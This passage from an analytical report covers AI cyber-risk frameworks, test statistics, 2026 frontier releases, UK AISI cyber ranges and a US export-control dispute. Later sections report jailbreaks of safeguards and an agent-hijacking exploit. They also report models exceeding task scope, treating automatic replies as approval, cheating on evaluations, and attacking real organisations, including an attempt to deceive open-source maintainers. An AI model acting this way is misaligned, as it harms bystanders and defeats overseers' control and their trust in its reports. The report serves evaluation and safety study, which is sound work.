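Google DeepMind's framework leans towards the first rule, because it treats a model's cyber risk as acceptable if the assessment does not indicate that the model has reached a critical level. The alert thresholds soften this by starting the work earlier. OpenAI's framework has no category for inconclusive results beyond calling for more research, but it requires the company to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. Precautionary classification goes further by treating the model as if it had already crossed the threshold, because the tests cannot show that it hasn't.

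OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the same choice on a much smaller scale. Automated monitors check its models during training and alert the safety, security and research teams when they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If they needed conclusive proof of a violation to pause it, the model would keep running through most ambiguous alarms.

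### What a clean test is worth

A simple invented example shows how far a test can settle the matter. Before testing, a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is above a threshold. Its test catches 80% of models that are above the threshold, but it also wrongly flags 10% of those below. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
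| Above the threshold | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Below the threshold | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Of the 760 models with a clean result, 40 are above the threshold, or about 5%. Of the 240 that the test flags, 160 are above it, or about 67%. The first figure can also come from Bayes' rule, which combines the starting probability with the error rates of the test:

P(above, given a clean result) = (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 5.3%

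So a positive result leaves a one in three chance that the model is below the threshold, and a clean result leaves a one in nineteen chance that it is above. A company that waits to be certain either way would need a much better test.

The starting probability matters as much as the test. If the company had started at 50%, a clean result would have left an 18% chance that the model was above the threshold. Two people can therefore honestly disagree about releasing a model after seeing the same clean result. The same result may also be less reassuring now than it was last year, because each generation starts from a higher probability.

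OpenAI's warning of December 2025 seems to reflect such a change in the starting probability. Scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI expected the trend to continue, and from then on it planned and evaluated as though each new model could be High.

A second test can help only if its errors have different causes from the first test's. If two equally good tests made independent errors, two clean results would lower the 20% to about 1.2%. But if both tests missed the danger because neither gave the model enough time, the second would add almost nothing. Following an automated test with a test by an expert who works differently is probably more informative than repeating the automated test.

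### How harm and delay settle the choice

The company still has to decide what to do with a 5% chance. Let *p* be the chance that the model is above the threshold, *H* the harm to expect from releasing it if it is, and *D* the cost of waiting until better safeguards are ready. If the wait removes the danger, the company should wait when

*p* × *H* > *D*.

Say that waiting costs $100 million. The table gives the expected harm from releasing the model straight away, using the probabilities from the example.

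| Harm if the model is above the threshold | After a clean test | After a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million: release | $67 million: release |
| $1 billion | $53 million: release | $667 million: wait |
| $10 billion | $526 million: wait | $6.7 billion: wait |

The test affects the decision only in the middle row. In the top row, the harm is too small to justify delaying release, even if the test is positive. In the bottom row, the company should delay release even if the test is clean, so it may as well start building the safeguards before the result comes in. This is the argument for precautionary classification.

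Nobody knows *H*. A company might guess that releasing a model above the threshold would create a 1% chance of an attack causing $200 billion in damage, which makes *H* $2 billion. After a clean test the expected harm is $105 million, so the company should wait, but only narrowly. If it lowers its guess from 1% to 0.9%, the expected harm falls below $95 million and it should release the model. Experts could easily disagree by far more than 0.1 percentage points.

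The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies write detailed scenarios of who would attack, which flaws they would use, how the attack would unfold and how much damage it would do. It then recommends looking for the stages where a model's help would make the most difference. The 1% would still be an estimate rather than a measurement, but the scenarios show how it was reached, so others can challenge it.

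The developer also bears most of the losses from delay, while hospitals, banks and the public suffer most of the harm. A company that counted only a tenth of the harm in the bottom row would act as though it were in the middle row and release the model after a clean test, even if everyone involved were careful and honest. It therefore matters who makes the decision, and in all three frameworks it is someone inside the company.

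Precaution is more burdensome at some thresholds than others. If OpenAI wrongly treats a model as High, it builds unnecessary safeguards but can still release the model. Wrongly treating a model as Critical also slows research, because the stricter controls apply during development. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it introduced in the summer of 2026 took computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. A company would therefore probably be quicker to assume that a model is High than that it is Critical.

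### The releases of 2026

#### GPT-5.3-Codex, February

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to be treated this way. The decision followed from the December warning, since OpenAI had already been preparing for a High model. It also fits the arithmetic above, because the classification led OpenAI to release the model with more safeguards rather than withhold it.

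#### Claude Mythos Preview, April

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of zero-day flaws. It gave the model only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic was less uncertain about this model's capability because of the flaws it had found, but could not know how much damage the public would do with it.

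The policy in force at the time almost certainly had no cyber threshold either, since Anthropic mentions none in its summaries of the changes it made that spring. But one of them, on 2 April, made it clearer that the company could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. A company can evidently be cautious without a threshold, but outsiders could not have predicted the decision, and the policy would not have required the same caution for the next model with similar skills.

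#### GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders, a kind of safeguard its framework calls "trust-based access". This safeguard rests on the claim that the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm. The framework's examples of supporting measures include identity checks, existing customer relationships, and ways to stop banned users from opening new accounts.

Vetting users makes it less important to know whether the model is slightly above or below a threshold, as long as those users are trustworthy. But the company then has to judge people as well as the model, and it will make mistakes there too.

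#### GPT-6 Astra, August and September

Astra is the best-documented case because OpenAI published its reasoning at several stages. In early August, internal tests showed large gains in coding and hacking. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it announced this the next day.

OpenAI acted before it had a firmer answer. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing the model. On 18 August, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still on hold. OpenAI was moving its safety research to the new, more isolated systems first.

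This was a partial halt, since smaller-scale work continued under the new controls. Whether it satisfied the framework depends on whether those controls count as the "specified" safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI had described what it was doing but had not yet written a general standard for Critical models into the framework. On 18 August, it was still saying it would revise the framework later.

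On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. Experts had set it to work on a hardened버 browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that began when someone opened a file. The attack escaped the sandbox, which is meant to keep web content away from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

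These results are impressive, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI may have had other, unpublished results, or its experts may have reasoned that a model able to defeat these targets could defeat others. Either way, the designation required judgement. OpenAI was probably right to err on the side of caution, because by then the evidence of dangerous skill was strong and only its breadth was in doubt.

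On the same day, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, which was harder to show. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had 20 different jailbreaks, and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would get past the refusals about 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the refusals were clearly not enough on their own. The classifiers and account monitoring might still catch an attacker who got past them.

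OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no figure for what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had in particular criticized the sections on safeguards for generally not stating a level of assurance, and concluded that the framework therefore wasn't much of a commitment. With Astra, OpenAI judged the capability, built the safeguards and decided they were enough.

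The release began on 3 September, two days after the designation and 27 days after the first warning. The formal finding seems to have caused little extra delay because OpenAI had been preparing for it since 7 August. A precautionary classification has the practical advantage of letting a developer strengthen its controls before it has proof. Had OpenAI waited for proof, it would have had to delay the release by most of those weeks or release the model with weaker controls.

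OpenAI also limited Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to the first testers and planned to extend them to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra would refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seemed riskier than usual.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate activity, including work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API would stop. A business that leaves an agent running overnight could lose the night's work because of a false alarm.

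#### Gemini 4 Argon, September

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted access at first. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the remaining risk. Google can therefore begin a restricted release before collecting evidence about a model's abilities, whereas OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber capabilities after collecting such evidence.

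### Time for defenders

A company can choose a limited release instead of releasing a model to everyone or withholding it. In the bottom row of the earlier table, the harm would be $10 billion. Suppose that in this case a limited release costs the company $40 million in lost business and leaves a tenth of the danger.

| Choice | Expected cost after a clean test | Expected cost after a positive test |
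|---|---|---|
| General release | $526 million | $6.7 billion |
| Limited release | $93 million | $707 million |
| Wait | $100 million | $100 million |

Limited release is slightly better than waiting when a test indicates that the model is probably below the threshold, but much worse when it indicates that the model is probably above it, because even a tenth of a large danger is too much. The exception is when the users are so trustworthy that restricting access to them removes nearly all of the danger.

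The table leaves out the main argument for limited release, which is that the model's first users can make everyone else safer. A trusted team can use the model to find a flaw, so that the software's maker can write a fix and the software's users can install it. Attackers who later get a model capable of finding the same flaw can't exploit it on updated machines. If these fixes prevent enough damage, limited release could be better than waiting, even after a positive test.

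The number of people who benefit depends on who gets access. If the maker of a popular browser uses the model to fix flaws in it, hundreds of millions of people are safer, whereas a bank that uses the model to find flaws in its own network mainly protects itself and its customers. When only a fixed number of organizations can have access, software makers should usually come first.

The head start also has to be long enough for people to install the fixes. Browsers can update themselves within days, but a hospital scanner or a power station's control system may go unpatched for months until an engineer can take it out of service. A few weeks of limited release might therefore protect most browsers but hardly any power stations.

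Starting with a few hundred users also lets the developer watch how they use the model, fix any safeguards they get past, and then admit more people. OpenAI's framework lists this kind of gradual expansion, with careful monitoring, as a possible safeguard.

### Unequal access, leaks and rivals

One objection is that only some defenders get the model. Companies choose partners they already know, and these tend to be large organisations with good security teams. Small hospitals and volunteer maintainers, who may need the help more, are easily left out. If an attacker gets an equally good model from another source, those left out are no better protected than before.

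Developers could admit more partners, but that increases the risk of leaks. If each partner has a 1% chance per year of leaking its access, the chance that at least one does in a given year is about 39% with 50 partners and about 87% with 200. Companies therefore have to trade fairness against security, and better vetting reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Stolen weights are worse than a stolen account, because the developer can close the account once someone notices but cannot recall the weights, just as it cannot recall published ones. For models at its cyber threshold, Google DeepMind recommends security that can stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might be interested in these models, but it decided against stricter protection because it expects automated defences to adapt and thinks the added security is probably not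 worth the harm to innovation.

Fixing flaws can also help attackers, who can compare a program before and after an update to work out which flaw the maker fixed, and then attack people who have not installed the update. This is a problem with all security updates, but a model that finds thousands of flaws at once would lead to far more of them. Small organisations that cannot install them fast enough might be worse off for a while, even if nobody misuses the model.

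Competition also makes the decision harder. If a competitor releases an equally capable model to everyone, attackers can use that one, and a company that held its own model back loses customers for little benefit. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that some safeguards have much less social value unless the rest of the industry adopts them. Anthropic similarly warns that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

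This argument is a stronger case for ending limited release than for never starting it. A rival usually needs time to catch up, and defenders can use that time even if it lasts only a few months. But the argument does mean that a developer should get the model to the right defenders quickly and tell the others roughly when they will get access. On 1 September, OpenAI promised that Daybreak Blue access would follow the first testers but gave no date, so a security team outside the first group could not plan around it.

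## What cyber tests can show before a release

Anyone who sets a threshold for a model's hacking skill, whether a developer or the NSA, needs a way to measure that skill. Testers give the model small hacking puzzles, have it attack simulated company networks, and compare how well people hack with and without its help. Separately, they try to get past its safeguards.

Much of the public evidence comes from UK AISI, which by the end of 2025 had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

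### Puzzles and simulated networks

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag challenge, a format from hacking contests. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or website, and the model has to exploit the weakness to read it. Such tests are easy to mark because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. UK AISI has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover separate skills, such as attacking websites, breaking encryption and working out how a program works without its source code.

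Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level cyber task. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time, as UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported.

A real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that is good at each step can still fail to link them into a complete attack. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) also criticised the puzzles for being unrealistic and for leaving out the monitoring that a defender would do. UK AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish.

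One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Counting steps lets testers compare models that never finish.

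UK AISI planted a weakness in The Last Ones, so there was always a route to find, but its newest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete way through, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The testers told the models to gain administrator control of the research part of the network but gave them no advice on how to do it.

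UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed on its hardened cyber range, but on 1 December it announced that two had. One was GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November. Its successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

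The table combines these results with those in UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May) and the run counts in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: company network, 32 steps | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| | Mythos Preview, later version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
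| | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: industrial control system, 7 steps | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| | Mythos Preview, later version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: hardened company network, no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds in 3 of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 more than a third of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed, is better evidence of improvement. Chance is a much less likely explanation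 for the Zero Energy results.

### How long a task a model can complete

A time horizon summarizes a model's results on many tasks as one number. UK AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its narrow tasks, then uses a model's successes and failures to estimate the length of task it could complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, which is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes.

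The number is most useful for following progress. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated the doubling time, *d*, at 8 months, or about 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and UK AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. METR's results for software engineering, a related but broader skill, implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

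The estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 when any one model is left out. The human times are less certain, because UK AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, so there is little data at the top of the scale.

Different kinds of test can also give different results. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on UK AISI's narrow tasks, but only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the ranges. A developer that had seen only the narrow-task scores would have thought the model three months more advanced than the range results suggested.

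### People with and without the model

A human uplift study compares people who have the model with similar people who don't, a comparison that GAO's covert test of four chatbots lacked. If 12 of 40 amateurs broke into a test network with the model's help and 4 of 40 did so without it, the model would have raised the success rate from 10% to 30%.

OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's critical level both concern uplift, or how much attackers gain from a model, but a cyber range shows only what the model can do alone. Experts might take the model much further by correcting it when it gets stuck, or they might already be able to do everything it can and gain mostly speed. Help Net Security notes that UK AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, although it thought human guidance could improve their results.

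### Testing the safeguards

UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards off, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the results do not describe the public product. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber help and required extra vetting for wider access. This reply does not contradict the test, which measured only the capabilities that the safeguards have to block.

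One way to measure safeguards is to time how long skilled testers take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that the time UK AISI's testers needed had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The testers still found a way past every system they tested.

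Safeguards that take an expert several hours to break will deter a casual user, but probably not a criminal group. Hours of human effort may also soon be a poor measure of how well safeguards hold up. In February 2026, UK AISI presented an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool would need much less skill.

Testers also look for flaws in the product around the model. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. Its staff found two flaws that they first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, after further analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent and could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI cites the work as an example of outside testing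 that made its products safer.

### Whether the model stays within its task

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safeguards also have to stop the model from acting without authorisation. That needs a different kind of test, where nobody asks for the harmful act and testers watch whether the model does it anyway.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation with the cyber classifiers off. Astra carried out a complete attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After the testers rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra still occasionally broke those limits.

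The newer model often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. The automatic reply was to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated this as approval even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

In OpenAI's own tests of realistic browsing and office work, by contrast, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. Both results may be right, since a model can be more careful with a user's files and less careful when it is trying to solve a hard hacking task. A company that tested only one of these settings would misjudge the other. OpenAI seems to accept this. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

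### Why the results remain uncertain

#### Missing defenders

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no security staff and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms, so scores on them may overstate how well a model would do against a defended network. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and end the attack.

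Zero Energy is harder, but its defenses were still incomplete. Its machines had automatic protection, but nobody was there to respond to alerts. The testers had turned off one group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent updates. They also misconfigured the network, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in. UK AISI's result therefore shows what a model can do once it is partly inside a network. The institute plans to test models starting from both outside and partly inside in the next version.

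Real networks can also be easier targets than cyber ranges, because they have users who make mistakes and old systems that nobody has replaced. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided. That is an expert's judgement about how badly many companies defend themselves, which tests on a range cannot measure.

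#### Tools and computing budget

Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually cap the number a model may use. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that each tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by about the same amount. It found no point at which the gains stopped.

A low token limit can hide a skill entirely. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. At least half of those successes would have counted as failures under a limit of 10 million, which UK AISI had used for some earlier models on The Last Ones. Weak software for connecting a model to its tools can also hide a skill, and an attacker may build better software than the testers had.

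UK AISI still caps models at 2.5 million tokens when it measures their time horizons, so that it can compare new models with old ones. The cap is sensible for measuring a trend, but the results would be a poor basis for deciding that a particular model is safe, since a determined attacker has no reason to stop at that limit.

#### Recognising the test, and cheating

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or hide what it can do. UK AISI called this the main limitation of its September results on Astra. In April, it reported an experiment in which an agent inside one of its sandboxes, which are sealed test environments, worked out the institute's name despite measures to prevent this.

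Cheating can raise a score instead. A model that finds the answer in a file the testers left accessible has not shown that it could have broken in. In July, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. Testers can check how a model reached its answer and discard false successes, but only if they notice them. Because the two problems bias results in opposite directions, testers can't correct for them by adding a margin.

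#### Running out of hard tasks

Mythos Preview completed all six of UK AISI's longest narrow tasks every time, even under the 2.5 million cap. When a model completes every task, testers learn that it can do their hardest ones, but not how much harder a task it could do. Without the cap, success rates were so high that UK AISI could not calculate a horizon.

METR has had the same problem. In May it said its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and in June it did not consider its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

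Some tests are still too hard for new models to complete. The security company Irregular has models attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did substantially better than its predecessor on the easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none in the highest class, "Elite". Until models solve them, such challenges let testers detect the next improvement. UK AISI expected Zero Energy to serve this purpose for months.

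#### The wrong version, and too little time

Developers keep training a model while outsiders test it. UK AISI's April results for Mythos Preview were out of date by May, when a later version finished a cyber range that the earlier one had failed to finish. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI, and OpenAI has said it was a pre-release version.

GPT-6 Astra's median successful run lasted 42.6 hours, so a tester with four days could fit in only two such runs one after another. Running many copies at once produces more results but doesn't help a tester who wants to study the first run before designing the second. No one could build a range like Zero Energy in the 30 days that the June order allows, so it has to be ready before the model arrives. Even then, the model may solve it on the first day.

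### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, several tests of hacking skill turned into real attacks. METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face and found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part, and that they seemed to be looking mainly for how the evaluation was scored. Their attempts to cheat on the test harmed a company that had nothing to do with it.

Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems because a contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July.

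The halt does not seem to have covered UK AISI, which had a problem with an Anthropic model two days later. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

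UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, because a capable human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' classifiers to see what the models could do. Both choices were common practice and make a test more informative, but they also removed two of the barriers between the agents and the public. No agent had escaped from a sandbox. Agents misbehaved in some runs where a mistake in the instructions had made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but also in others where they had everything they needed.

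UK AISI stopped the related tests within an hour of the alert and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It has since begun to tighten control of internet access, monitor tests while they run and check beforehand that each task has a legitimate solution. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which protects bystanders but also denies the model tools and information that an attacker would have. This is another reason to treat the scores as minimums.

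UK AISI found details of past incidents valuable for designing behavioural tests like the one it gave Astra in September. But such tests cover only kinds of failure that have already happened. The institute calls the search for new kinds an urgent and open problem.

Other incidents were still coming to light in late September, when Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. After incidents like these, a developer has to treat giving testers a model without its safeguards as a decision about access, and the containment has to be strong enough for the model's worst behaviour.

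### Which release questions a test can answer

Cyber tests are most useful for comparing models. UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models on the same cyber range, so flaws in the range are unlikely to explain why one model always failed and the others always succeeded. A developer can use such a comparison to judge whether a release would give attackers capabilities they can't already get.

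Comparing open and closed models also helps a developer planning a limited release estimate how long its partners have to fix their software before others have a similar tool. In July, UK AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027.

Whether a test can show that a model has crossed a threshold depends on how the developer worded the threshold. Part of OpenAI's Critical level, the novel attack on a hardened target, reads almost like a test. Zero Energy comes close to that attack, except that the setup error gave the models a head start. Google DeepMind's level is based on added harm, which also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well their targets defend themselves, and a cyber range can't measure either of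 these.

A model's failure on a test supports a narrower claim. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that testers can make statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, but it is unclear how far a result applies in other settings. A developer can fairly claim that its model failed on small networks of a certain kind, with certain tools and a certain budget. To claim that the model is safe to release, the developer also needs arguments about what attackers could add.

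Safeguard tests are useful when they measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, but the results apply only to the version tested. A developer that changes its classifiers in the last week before release needs someone to attack them again.

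## How the US government restricted two releases in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted two releases of leading American models, the same month President Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their launch, and Anthropic took both offline. Two weeks later, White House officials asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved customers, and OpenAI agreed. Officials call the testing and release arrangements voluntary, but in practice they are voluntary only if a developer can refuse a request without facing consequences.

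### What testers had found before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic released both on 9 June. Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. In most of Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead. Less than three months earlier, as Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

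The safeguards were meant to limit strong cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a test in which Mythos 5 wrote working exploits for part of the Firefox browser, with some of its defences removed, in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold, but a separate compliance framework has two cyber tiers. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower tier, for models that still need human input to carry out large operations, and chose to add the safeguards to Fable anyway.

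UK AISI tested the launch version of those safeguards. Within a few hours, its staff found a jailbreak that worked for single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. UK AISI described these as interim results from a compressed testing window, and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

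Less is public about the American tests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not name the US agency or disclose its share of the hours or its findings. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that the government did not object.

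Governments had tested the model, and the British testers had already found partial ways past its safeguards, but there was no published rule about which result should delay a launch. Although the agencies were still designing the process in Trump's order, several sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

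### From a phone call to an export control

Shortly after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models. On 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

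The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to act. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Business Recorder). A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" was to blame. Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated.

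In Anthropic's account, officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat they did not describe. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company ever refused to fix anything. The commerce secretary's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

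Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models and that it did not do so before the letter came. They disagree about whether Anthropic also refused to fix the models, and whether it had enough information to do so. A developer with 90 minutes and no description of the problem can shut a model down but is unlikely to be able to fix it.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the export controls. A newer dispute concerned access to Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South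 Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the episode damaged trust and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

That history helps explain why the letter covered Mythos 5. A way to bypass Fable's safeguards reveals nothing new about a model that Anthropic had deliberately released without them. Concern about who had access to Mythos, and in which countries, would explain its inclusion much better. Amazon's report was probably the trigger for the controls but only part of the reason for them.

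### How serious the bypass was

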